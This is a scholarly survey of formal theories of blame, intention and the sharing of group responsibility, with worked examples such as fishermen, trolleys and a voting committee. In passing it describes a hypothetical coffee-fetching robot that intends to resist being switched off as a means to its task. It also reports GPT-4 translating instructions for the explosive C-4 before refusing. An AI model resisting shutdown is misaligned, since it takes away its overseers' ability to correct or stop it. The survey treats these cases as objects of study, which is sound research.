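Holding agents to reasonable beliefs does not always help. Fishermen who rightly expect everyone else to overfish have almost no blameworthiness for the collapse of the stock, and their beliefs are already reasonable. Beckers raises the same problem with a firing squad of ten trained marksmen. If each is certain that the others will shoot, each has a degree of blameworthiness of 0, and Beckers finds it unacceptable that nobody would be responsible for the death.

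### Does reluctance count as a cost?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count emotional cost, so finding it distasteful to help lowers an agent's degree of blameworthiness. Suppose the man on the beach despises the swimmer so much that rescuing her would cost him 80 and calling for help would cost him 60. With N still at 100, the scores are 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for rescuing her and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for calling for help. His contempt has reduced his degree of blameworthiness from 0.49 to 0.16. Kindness has the opposite effect. If a woman on the beach also does nothing, but her distress at watching the swimmer struggle costs her 20, a rescue would cost her only 10 more than doing nothing, and her degree is 0.63. The formula makes her nearly four times as blameworthy as the man, although he is surely more to blame.

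Leaving out all emotional costs would go too far. Someone who nearly drowned as a child may be so frightened of the water that a rescue would lower his utility by 80 as well. His fear seems a fair excuse for not swimming out, though not for failing to call for help, and his degree of blameworthiness, 0.38, reflects this. The result is reasonable for him but not for the contemptuous man, and the formula cannot distinguish the two cases because fear and contempt both enter it only as a loss of utility.

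The problem becomes worse if a program infers utilities from what people do. Hammond and Belle's program did this when no utilities were given, on the assumption that people choose an action with a probability proportional to its expected utility. If so, people who seldom help must find helping costly, and their record of not helping becomes a reason to blame them less. The assumption also did poorly on data from a management game, where Hammond and Belle found no obvious positive correlation between how often players used a strategy and how happy they were with the result.

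In their trolley survey, with 360 answers, personal attachment lowers blameworthiness in the same way. A hundred people are on the main track, and the bystander cannot tell whether the people on the side track are five strangers or his own family. When the probability that they are his family rises from 0.3 to 0.6, his degree of blameworthiness for letting the hundred die falls from 0.153 to 0.110. Many people would accept that discount for a parent, but a man who cares only about people of his own race would get the same kind of discount for letting others die.

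Letting society set the costs is an obvious remedy, and Friedenberg and Halpern permit it. They treat the cost function as an input separate from the agent's beliefs, so a judge could combine the man's own beliefs with society's costs. Society might count danger and effort but not contempt or distress at watching. The man who despises the swimmer and the kind woman would then both be blameworthy to degree 0.49. This would also put everyone's costs on one scale, so that a given N means the same thing for each person.

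Using society's costs answers the objection in this case, but only because society has already judged that contempt is no excuse. Setting one cost of rescue for everyone would also be unfair to weak swimmers, who face more danger. The costs would have to vary with people's circumstances and abilities but not with their attitudes, and a severe fear of water is hard to classify. If a prejudiced society regards touching a member of a despised group as a heavy burden, its cost function would reduce everyone's blame for leaving such a person to drown. I still prefer society's costs to the agent's own, since people can at least argue about them in public.

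Even when the cost of an action is agreed, its extra cost depends on which alternative it is compared with. Cao and Naumov discuss the death of a two-year-old girl in the Chinese city of Foshan in 2011, after a van ran her over and eighteen people passed by without helping. In their simplified version, helping means paying 1,000 yuan towards her medical bill. One passer-by is on his way to spend 1,000 yuan on a wheelchair for his ill child. If he ignores the girl and keeps his money, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula reduces his blame, because helping would have cost him 1,000 yuan more. If he ignores her and buys the wheelchair, the formula doesn't reduce his blame, because helping would have cost him nothing extra. He is therefore more blameworthy under the formula if he spends the money on his child than if he keeps it.

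Cao and Naumov think the full cost of helping is probably the better measure here, but they accept that the extra cost is more sensible when a company spends too little on safety. If a builder spends 10 million on a bridge that collapses, and another 10,000 would have kept it standing, only the 10,000 should reduce his blame, because he had to spend the 10 million anyway.

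## Intention as what the agent acted for

A builder who skimps on a bridge to save money and one who skimps because he wants it to fall can have the same degree of blameworthiness for its collapse. Both could have lowered the risk by the same amount at the same extra cost, but they had different intentions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention in the same 2018 paper, separately for acts and for outcomes.

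On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, an agent intended an act if he performed it, had at least one alternative and expected no alternative to be better by his own utilities. An epileptic does not intend a seizure because he has no alternative. Someone who obeys a gunman intends what he does if the model includes refusing and being shot as an alternative, but not if it includes no alternative. The philosopher Donald Davidson described a climber who could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. On this account he did not intend to let go, because he had no alternative at that moment.

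This definition assumes that people always do what they think best. A smoker may light a cigarette on purpose while believing she would be better off without it, and the definition then implies that she did not intend to light it.

### Settling the outcome in advance

To find out which outcomes someone acted for, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask whether he would still have had a reason to act if those outcomes had already been settled. One takes a set of outcomes, holds them as the act would leave them and calculates the expected utility of each alternative. The set is enough to explain the act if:

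expected utility of the act ≤ expected utility of the best alternative, with the set held fixed

The set must also be minimal, meaning no smaller part of it passes the same test. The agent intends to affect every outcome in such a set.

In their main example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. Louis assigns a utility of 100 to Rufus's death, 0 to Sibella's and −200 to going to jail. Suppose the bomb is certain to kill both and Louis has a 0.1 chance of going to jail. Planting it then has an expected utility of 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 80. If he assigns 50 to each death, the expected utility is still 80. The table gives the expected utility of staying at home under both sets of utilities.

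| Held fixed while Louis stays at home | Rufus's death worth 100 | Each death worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Sibella's death | 0 | 50 |
| Rufus's death | 100 | 50 |
| Both deaths | 100 | 100 |

When only Rufus's death matters to Louis, settling it makes staying at home worth 100, which is more than 80, so Louis intends that death. Settling both deaths also gives 100, but the pair is not minimal because settling Rufus's death alone is enough. Louis therefore does not intend to kill Sibella, although he knows that she will die.

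When he values both deaths, staying at home is worth only 50 if one of them is guaranteed, so he would still plant the bomb to cause the other. Under a test that took one outcome at a time, he would therefore not count as intending to kill anyone. He would stay at home only if both deaths were guaranteed, so he intends both.

### Intending and hoping

A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend that death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends a particular result only if he thinks it possible and no other possible result of that kind has a higher expected utility. In this case, the result with the highest expected utility is the cure.

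They found it less natural to say that an agent intends an outcome when success is unlikely. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win five million dollars, but it sounds odd to say that he *intends* to win it. Similarly, a surgeon who thinks an operation has a 30 percent chance of success hopes for, rather than intends, a cure. They suggested that hoping might cover all reasonably good results, such as a smaller prize or ten more years of life.

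Criminal law does not make this distinction. Ashton (2021) explains in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* that an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill if he hits. Otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. The legal usage seems better for judging blame, since the assassin has the same aim whatever his chances. Requiring the best result is also too strict. It would mean that a burglar who thinks a safe may contain either a thousand dollars or a million intends to steal only the million, even if he would gladly have broken in for the thousand.

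### Which alternatives to compare

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the act only with a chosen reference set of alternatives, because comparing it with everything the agent could have done sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose Daniel, a philanthropist, values each school or clinic he supports at 1. One programme supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, another supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, and running either costs him 1. He chooses the first, which is worth 8 to him after the cost.

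If the reference set includes the other programme, he seems to intend to support only the schools. With the 5 schools settled, switching would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. With the 4 clinics settled, it would be worth only 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. But if the reference set contains only doing nothing, neither the schools (5) nor the clinics (4) is enough, while both together are worth 9. He then intends to support both, which is the answer they wanted.

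In another of their examples, a man gets a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could instead have taken a job that paid the same and pleased his parents, or not worked. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money anyway. Both answers are reasonable because they compare his choice with different alternatives.

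The choice of reference set is harder to defend when it depends on what society expects. Suppose a man can save either George, or Tom and Jim, but saving Tom and Jim would ruin his new shoes. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and any rescue costs him 1. He saves George, which is worth 9 to him, because saving the other two would be worth only 8.5. If his act is compared only with doing nothing, he intends only to save George. To conclude that he also intends to spare his shoes, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add the "moral" choice, saving Tom and Jim, to the reference set. If his shoes were safe in any case, that choice would be worth 19, and he would prefer it to saving George. The conclusion is surely right, but what a man intends should not depend on what others think he ought to have done. It would be better to include the alternative because he actually considered it.

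### The trolley, the loop and double effect

The doctrine of double effect is a moral rule that permits an act with bad effects only if the agent intends the good effects, does not intend the bad ones as an end or a means, and the good outweighs the bad. To apply the rule, we need to know which effects the agent intended, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test lets us calculate this.

For the bystander at the lever, let each death count as −1, so pulling the lever is worth −1. If the five were going to survive anyway, leaving the lever alone would be worth 0 and he would not pull it, so he intends to save them. If the man on the side track were going to die anyway, leaving the lever alone would be worth −6 and the bystander would still pull it. He therefore does not intend the man's death, and the doctrine permits pulling the lever.

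In a variant known as the loop, the side track rejoins the main track before the five people, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use separate variables for the trolley hitting him, his death and the trolley stopping, and the hit causes both the death and the stop. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner then show what happens if they combine the hit and the death into a single variable.

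| Case | Held fixed while the bystander leaves the lever alone | Value | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trolley | The man's death | −6 | No |
| Loop, hit and death separate | The hit | −1 | Yes |
| Loop, hit and death separate | The man's death | −6 | No |
| Loop, hit and death as one variable | The man's death | −1 | Yes |

If the hit and the death are separate variables, holding the death fixed does not stop the trolley, because only the hit does that. If they are a single variable, the death stops it. The bystander's intention therefore depends on the choice of variables, even when his beliefs about the tracks and his utilities stay the same. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using one variable if he cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. This ties the choice to how he thinks, but it favours anyone who distinguishes finely between a blow and its result.

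The doctrine may forbid pulling the lever in the loop case under either model, since being hit by a trolley is bad even apart from the death. This would fit people's tendency to judge pulling the lever less permissible in that case. But to get this result, the modeller has to list the hit among the bad effects.

A further variant is awkward for the doctrine. Suppose the man on the ordinary side track is planning to blow up ten other people. The bystander would still pull the lever if only the five rescues, or only the man's death, were guaranteed whatever he did, so he intends both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner wanted this result, and it seems right. Yet the doctrine as they state it would now forbid pulling the lever, because the man's death has become a means, even though pulling it saves fifteen people rather than the original five.

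### A student who wants good grades and a job

Beckers found a case in which the definition misses an obvious intention. If a student studies, she gets good grades, and the grades get her a job. She values the grades at 10, the job at 10 and studying itself at −1, so studying is worth 19 in total. If she were guaranteed the grades, she would also get the job, and not studying would be worth 20. If she were guaranteed only the job, not studying would be worth 10. Guaranteeing the grades is therefore enough to make not studying better, so the grades alone form a minimal set, and the definition implies that she does not intend to get the job.

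Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner repair this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her, and giving it the value of 10. Settling both the accomplishment and the job makes not studying worth 20, while settling only one makes it worth 10. Both now belong to a minimal set, so she intends the job. She still intends the grades, because settling them brings about everything she wants.

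The problem arises only because she values the grades for their own sake. If she valued them only as a way to the job, the original model would have given the right answer. The repair works by separating the grades as a means from whatever makes them valuable in themselves. But someone has to notice that the separation is necessary, because a program with the original model would return the wrong answer without warning.

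### Commitment to a plan

In an older approach from artificial intelligence, the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman and in 1990 defined intention as choice with commitment. According to *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an agent with such an intention has to work out how to achieve it, rules out conflicting intentions and keeps track of whether its attempts succeed. In Ashton's example, someone in London who intends to fly to Los Angeles tomorrow cannot also intend to fly to Shenzhen.

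Cohen and Levesque's logic has operators for beliefs and goals. As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe it, an agent intends an outcome, roughly, if he has a plan that he justifiably believes will bring it about and did not intend the opposite before carrying out the plan. The logic can represent an agent who sticks to a plan over time. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's own definition, as they apply it to single acts, does not cover this. But Cohen and Levesque's logic has no utilities and cannot express counterfactuals, so it does not identify which of several desired results would have been enough to make the agent act.

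The difference matters in a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man driving off to murder his uncle becomes so agitated that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Cohen and Levesque need an extra condition to exclude goals reached by accident, whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner need only the man's beliefs and utilities. He thought it extremely unlikely that the pedestrian was his uncle and would have preferred not to hit him, so under their definition he did not intend to run him over.

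*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) continues the work on commitment. It defines an AI system's intention as a structure that includes a target and a condition for how long to pursue it. The intention can stay inactive until a situation calls for it. This definition works better than a test of single acts for an assistant that has to remember a task for weeks. It is less helpful for working out afterwards why a system did something if nobody programmed such a structure into it.

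### Side effects in law

Both approaches allow an agent to foresee a side effect without intending it, which is too lenient for criminal law. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to a man who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. The payout is worth 100 to him, going shopping instead is worth 1, and the passengers' deaths have a negative value. If the payout were guaranteed whatever he did, he would go shopping. He therefore intends the payout but not the deaths, just as Louis does not intend Sibella's death.

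An English jury can still convict the plane owner of murder, because it may infer intention if death was a virtual certainty and the defendant realised this. Lawyers call this oblique intent. In Ashton's definition, an agent who intends one result also obliquely intends a side effect if its probability exceeds a high threshold, given either the act alone or the act together with the intended result. The second possibility covers a bomb with only a 1.5 percent chance of exploding. The passengers will probably live, but they are almost certain to die if the owner achieves his intended result. The definition does not require the agent's utility function, which makes it easier to apply to a machine.

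By this definition Louis obliquely intends Sibella's death, which closes the bomber's loophole. But the bystander at the lever also obliquely intends the death of the man on the side track, which is just as certain, so the definition loses the distinction that excused the bystander. Something besides intention then has to excuse the bystander, and Ashton mentions double effect and the legal defence of necessity.

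Ashton's definition of *direct* intent, which covers what someone aims at, is also broad. It requires that the agent could have acted otherwise and could foresee the result, and that he either aimed at the result explicitly or had an option he thought less likely to cause it. Ashton defends the implicit kind of aim in the last condition by saying that courts rely on it when they infer a gunman's purpose from his pulling the trigger. Taken literally, though, the definition makes the passengers' deaths directly intended, since leaving the bomb at home would have made them less likely. That would leave almost no cases for oblique intent to cover.

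Ashton also defines ulterior intent, which is a commitment to do something later if certain circumstances arise. An investigator might establish this for software with a fixed policy by examining the program. Ashton notes that, oddly, a system that would commit a crime in some future situation might count as already committing one when its owner switches it on.

### Looking for intentions in machines

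In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) note that investigators can read a program's intentions from its code if its designers wrote them there. Systems that learn their behaviour from data contain no such statement of intentions. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) adapt Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to these systems and correct two faults they see in it: it can count an agent as intending something the agent cannot influence, and it can miss the result that was the agent's reason for acting.

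Ward and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends videos and earns reward when people watch. Its reward is highest when a user falls asleep with the app running, which the program can do nothing to cause. Because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require the best possible result, their definition implies that the program intends people to watch only by falling asleep. Ward and colleagues hold outcomes fixed only in particular contexts and require the set of contexts to be minimal too. Under their definition, the program intends people to watch in the contexts where its choice of video affects whether they watch. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, the agent's decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world.

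The definition also covers instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as means to something else. A robot that has to fetch coffee may need to get beans, work the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. If any of these steps were certain to happen anyway, the robot could leave it out of its plan. Under the definition, it therefore intends all of them, including resisting shutdown, even if its designers wanted only coffee.

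Applying the definition directly requires knowing what the agent believes and values. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural test, which fixes an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the test and the definition agree if the agent always chooses the best policy, however its environment is changed, and departs from its default only when doing so is strictly better.

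They apply the test to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. During one agent's training, the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put it directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for running there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, collected the coin and stopped heading for the end, so by the test it did intend to get the coin.

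Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it dropped hints. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but went on hinting when the user mentioned an apple. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the conversation towards monkeys. These are single exchanges, and the researchers had to judge whether a reply had changed in meaning.

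Another exchange was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. By the test, GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name shifted its priority from being helpful to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence affected more than GPT-4's information about what the user knew, so the change in behaviour is poor evidence of intention. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues more generally that the goals and beliefs of language models are often uncertain, which leaves many possible accounts of what a model intended.

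Cano Córdoba and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring only evidence of intention. To investigate a car that has hit a pedestrian, they calculate the probability of a collision under the car's own policy and under the safest and most dangerous of the policies they consider reasonable. If these probabilities are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.8, the car had a good deal of influence over the outcome, because the gap between the extremes is 0.7. Its behaviour was also close to that of a car trying to hit the pedestrian, scoring (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1), or about 0.86 out of 1.

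A high score does not distinguish aims from side effects. Planting the bomb makes both deaths as likely as possible, so Louis would score 1 for Sibella's death as well as Rufus's. When the evidence is unclear, Cano Córdoba and colleagues also examine similar scenarios, which could distinguish the two deaths if someone thought to include one where Sibella sits at another table. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that extends the method, still describes agreement on a formal definition of intention as an open problem.

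Other recent proposals require less than a full causal model. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) starts from a legal definition in which someone intends a result if he wants it, believes that his act might bring it about and acts because of that belief. This definition doesn't require planning, so the paper argues that an agent that has only learned by trial and error which acts earn rewards might intend results. It concedes that "belief" may be too strong a word for what the agent has learned.

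*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes that courts use an AI system's goal-directedness as a substitute for a guilty mind. A reward function designed to get around copyright protection would be direct evidence of an intent to infringe. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to a system's design, so that an outcome is intentional if it is the reason the system is structured as it is. This may be a good way to judge the designers, but it is a less reliable guide to what a trained system is pursuing. CoinRun's designers made the coin the goal of the game, but one of the agents ran to the end of the level regardless.

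## Dividing a group's blame among its members

As the fishermen example showed, each person's degree of blameworthiness under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is close to zero when many people bring about a bad outcome together. In the full example, from Friedenberg and Halpern, 100 fishermen live by a lake, and the fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish this year. All 100 overfish. Each is almost blameless under the definition, yet the group is clearly to blame. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate the group's blameworthiness and then divide it among the members.

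### What the group could have done together

The definition for groups compares what was going to happen with what the members could have brought about by coordinating. The fishermen could have lobbied politicians to limit catches, for example, or installed sensors to monitor each man's fishing. Each plan would have changed the probability that the fish die out. Its cost includes the effort of coordinating and whatever the members then have to do. As in the single-agent case, a plan's score is the reduction in risk, discounted for extra cost. The group's degree of blameworthiness is the highest score among the feasible plans.

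Suppose the fish were certain to die out, sensors would have lowered that probability to 0.1, and N is 100. If the sensors had an extra cost of 20, the group's degree of blame is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the fishermen had no common language and the extra cost was 95, the degree is only 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Whether they would have wanted to install sensors does not affect the degree.

Each smaller group within a group also has its own degree of blame. For example, a few powerful fishermen might have been able to fine anyone who overfished, while another few could have done nothing. Friedenberg and Halpern require that adding members never lowers a group's degree of blame, because the larger group can do anything the smaller one could.

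### Three axioms and the Shapley value

Friedenberg and Halpern propose three axioms for dividing the group's degree among individuals:

1. *Efficiency*: the members' degrees add up to the degree of the whole group.
2. *Symmetry*: renaming the members does not change anyone's degree.
3. *Strong monotonicity*: if a member adds at least as much to the blameworthiness of every group in one scenario as in another, her degree is at least as high in the first scenario.

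The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had introduced it in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. Each member's share is the amount they add when they join the group, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time.

Suppose Ann has a degree of blame of 0.2 based on what she could have achieved alone, Ben has a degree of 0 because he could have achieved nothing alone, and the two as a group have a degree of 1.

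| Order of joining | Ann adds | Ben adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, then Ben | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ben, then Ann | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 |

This case also shows why no other division satisfies the axioms. In a second scenario, neither Ann nor Ben could have achieved anything alone, and together they have a degree of 0.8. By symmetry and efficiency, each must get 0.4. Ben adds 0 alone and 0.8 to Ann in both scenarios. Strong monotonicity, applied in both directions, therefore gives him 0.4 in the original scenario too, and efficiency leaves 0.6 for Ann.

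The result for the fishermen is less satisfying. If they are all alike and the group's degree of blame is 0.72, each man's share is 0.0072, and it could never be more than 0.01. Each man is still almost blameless, and his share would be even smaller in a larger village, but the shares now add up to a substantial total. The division works better for small groups. If the ten marksmen in Beckers's firing squad could have refused together at no cost, the squad's degree of blame is 1 and each man's share is 0.1, even though each was certain that the others would shoot.

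### A committee that fails to pass a bill

In Friedenberg and Halpern's longest example, a committee of seven votes on a bill that needs four votes to pass. Every member thinks the bill should pass, but a member may gain by voting against it as long as it passes anyway, perhaps because her constituents dislike it. Five members vote no and the bill fails.

Member 1 voted no. She believed that each of the other six had a 60 percent chance of voting yes. She also believed that any number of members could pressure the committee at a cost of 100 each, and that each one who did would raise everyone's chance of voting yes by 5 percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost her another 2,000. The table shows how the results change for members with slightly different beliefs, costs or votes.

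| Member | Difference from member 1 | Group's degree | Her own degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | Changing her vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | Each person's pressure adds only 3 points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | Pressure costs 150 per person | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| 5 | The others start with a 40 percent chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

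According to member 1's beliefs, pressure from all seven would have raised the bill's chance of passing from 0.544 to 0.998. Friedenberg and Halpern do not give N, but a value of 5,000 reproduces their results. With that value, the extra cost of 700 reduces the gain from 0.453 to 0.390.

Member 2 is more blameworthy than member 1 because she could have changed her vote more easily. The group's degree of blameworthiness stays the same, since the best plan for all seven members is to apply pressure while members 1 and 2 keep their votes. Member 6 gets some blame despite voting yes, because she too could have put pressure on the others.

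Member 3 thinks pressure is less effective, so the group could have achieved less and its degree of blame falls from 0.390 to 0.317. Surprisingly, her own degree rises from 0.073 to 0.079. Calculating what each woman adds to groups of different sizes, with N = 5,000, shows why.

| Others already in the group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 adds | 0.196 | 0.115 | 0.077 | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.073 |
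| Member 3 adds | 0.183 | 0.135 | 0.086 | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.079 |

Six colleagues can almost guarantee the bill without member 1 when pressure works well, so she adds only 0.003, but they still need member 3 when it works badly. She also matters more to one or two colleagues, who can achieve little by pressure and gain a lot if she changes her vote.

Each row of the committee table uses a different member's beliefs and costs, so the individual degrees do not add up to any group's degree. By member 1's beliefs, her own degree is 0.073 and the other six members share the remaining 0.317, or about 0.053 each. Efficiency holds only when all the members' degrees are calculated from the same beliefs and costs, so a court dividing a fine among them would have to choose one set for everyone.

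### Can anyone divide the blame, or know its size?

The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that some collective responsibility cannot be divided at all. He compared it to the flavour of a good stew, which comes from the way the ingredients combine and so cannot be divided among them. Friedenberg and Halpern accept that Cooper would probably reject efficiency. His point has most force in the case of Ann and Ben. Of their total of 1, Ann could have achieved 0.2 alone, but the other 0.8 required them both. The Shapley value gives each of them half of that 0.8 because the axioms require an equal split, but nothing in the facts makes half of it Ann's. Someone who agrees with Cooper can still use the group's degree of blame and leave it undivided, because the proposal defines that degree separately from the division.

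Under joint and several liability, the owner of the $100 bottle could recover the full price from either of the two throwers, which suggests that the law sometimes treats each wrongdoer as fully to blame. Friedenberg and Halpern reply that courts consider more than blameworthiness when they impose penalties. Whoever pays can then try to recover part of the money from the others, and at that stage each wrongdoer's share of the blame matters. Friedenberg and Halpern also cite work by Ferey and Dehez, who used the Shapley value to divide damages in cases where the harm from each wrongdoer's act depends on what earlier wrongdoers did. The results fitted some earlier court decisions well. This is a good answer to the question of who finally pays, but it does not show that someone who kills with nine others is only a tenth as blameworthy as a lone killer.

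In practice, the cost of coordination is hard to estimate. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that a full model of how fishermen might persuade politicians or one another may be impossible to build. They simplify by attaching a cost directly to each probability distribution the group could have brought about. This makes the formula easier to write, but someone still has to estimate the costs, and in the fishermen example the estimate lowered the group's degree of blame from 0.72 to 0.045. An investigator can look for evidence such as whether the members could talk to each other and whether similar groups had managed to agree. Such rough evidence may support a range of values, but it is unlikely to justify the three decimal places used in the committee example.

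### Blame over many decisions

Friedenberg and Halpern allow each agent only one action. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, consider teams whose members make a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation they face next. The members share a single reward, and each follows a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every situation. The team's total blame is its expected reward under the best possible policies minus its expected reward under the actual ones. A smaller group's blame is how much its members could have raised the expected reward by changing their policies while everyone else kept theirs. The calculation does not depend on what the agents believed.

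The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing blame that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and a version of strong monotonicity. But Triantafyllou and colleagues also wanted blame to encourage good performance, so they added *performance monotonicity*, which requires that an agent not get more blame for switching to a policy that gives the team at least as good a result while the others keep their policies. They proved that no rule can satisfy this together with efficiency, symmetry and the requirement that agents who could not have improved anything get no blame.

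Their proof needs only two agents, whom we can again call Ann and Ben, who each make one decision. The table gives the team's reward for each pair of actions.

| | Ben chooses 0 | Ben chooses 1 | Ben chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Ann chooses 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ann chooses 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

If both choose 0, the team loses the whole 2 it could have had. Either of them could have prevented this alone, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets a blame of 1. If Ann chooses 1 instead, the team gets 0.9 and loses only 1.1. But Ben can no longer improve the result, so he gets no blame and Ann gets the whole 1.1, which is more than before even though she has helped the team.

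This is defensible as a judgment of who was at fault, because Ann's choice made Ben's irrelevant, but it creates a perverse incentive, since she would have got less blame for the worse choice. The problem also appeared in a simulation where one agent steered and a second could overrule it but incurred a penalty for doing so. Under the Shapley value, the second agent's blame was not lowest when it acted on accurate beliefs about its partner.

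Blaming each agent for the improvement it could have made alone satisfies performance monotonicity. In a simulated task with four agents, however, the blame added up to more than the team's total loss when any one agent could have fixed the problem. When fixing it took at least two agents, no agent was blamed, as with the fishermen. The Banzhaf index, which resembles the Shapley value but gives every group equal weight, can also assign more blame than the total loss.

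Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore proposed a compromise called average participation. For each possible group, the rule takes the improvement the group could have made and divides it equally among the members who could have made a difference to at least one group. It then averages these shares over all groups. Under this rule, Ann's blame in the game above falls from 1 to 0.73 when she makes the better choice. The total blame never exceeds the total loss, and the rule satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which applies when the same agents can make a difference before and after the change.

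Average participation gives up efficiency, since the members' shares can add up to less than the group's blame. In the earlier case where Ann had 0.2 alone and the pair had 1, it gives Ann 0.23 and Ben 0.17, which leaves 0.6 of the blame unassigned. In the fishermen's case almost all the blame is unassigned. If at least 91 men had to hold back to save the fish, groups that large are such a tiny fraction of all possible groups that each man's average is practically 0. The compromise therefore brings back the problem that Friedenberg and Halpern set out to solve.

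An investigator may also have only an estimate of each agent's policy. Triantafyllou and colleagues recommend giving each agent the lowest blame it would get under any plausible policy, so that uncertainty never increases anyone's blame. They name this safeguard after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to punish one innocent person. The safeguard, too, leaves some blame unassigned, and they warn that too little blame can encourage bad behaviour.

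They also acknowledge that their approach judges only by results. Suppose one driver runs a stop sign and can then do nothing to avoid a crash, while another, driving within the speed limit, would probably have avoided it by speeding. Their approach blames the law-abiding driver more.

### Later work: single runs and larger systems

An inquiry usually concerns one accident rather than a team's average performance, so *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) examined specific events in a series of decisions. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) studied a simulated sepsis patient whose treatment by a clinician and an AI system failed. If the clinician had overruled the AI system at step 10, the treatment would have succeeded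 with a probability of 0.82. Of this, 0.374 comes from how the two would have acted afterwards and 0.446 from changes in the patient's condition. The method uses the Shapley value to divide only the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI system, so efficiency means that their shares add up to the part of the effect that passed through their later decisions, not to the whole effect.

*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) uses the Shapley value to measure each state's responsibility for the outcome of a particular run of a system. It uses this rather than methods that look for the smallest group of states with which a given state can change the outcome. Those methods rank a state with one such group of size 3 above a state with hundreds of groups of size 4. Chockler and Halpern's measure, 1/(k+1), is open to a similar objection because it too depends only on the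 smallest set of changes.

Mu and Najib, in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, limit efficiency, the requirement that the members' shares add up to the whole, to the avoidable part of a risk. In their example, two cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. The chance of a crash would have been 0.2 if only the westbound car had braked, 0.6 if only the northbound car had, because it is more likely to slide, and 0.12 if both had. Braking by the westbound car thus lowers the risk by 0.8 if the other car does not brake and by 0.48 if it does, and its share of responsibility is the average, 0.64. The northbound car's share, calculated the same way, is only 0.24 because its braking would have reduced the risk less. The shares add up to 0.88, and neither car is responsible for the 0.12 risk that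 would have remained if both had braked.

Shapley's original axioms also included additivity, under which a member's shares in two separate problems add up to her share in the combined problem. Mu and Najib apply this to outcomes joined by "or" and find that it generally fails, because nobody is responsible for an outcome that was bound to happen, such as "they crash or they don't". They claim instead that responsibility for "A or B" is never more than responsibility for A plus responsibility for B.

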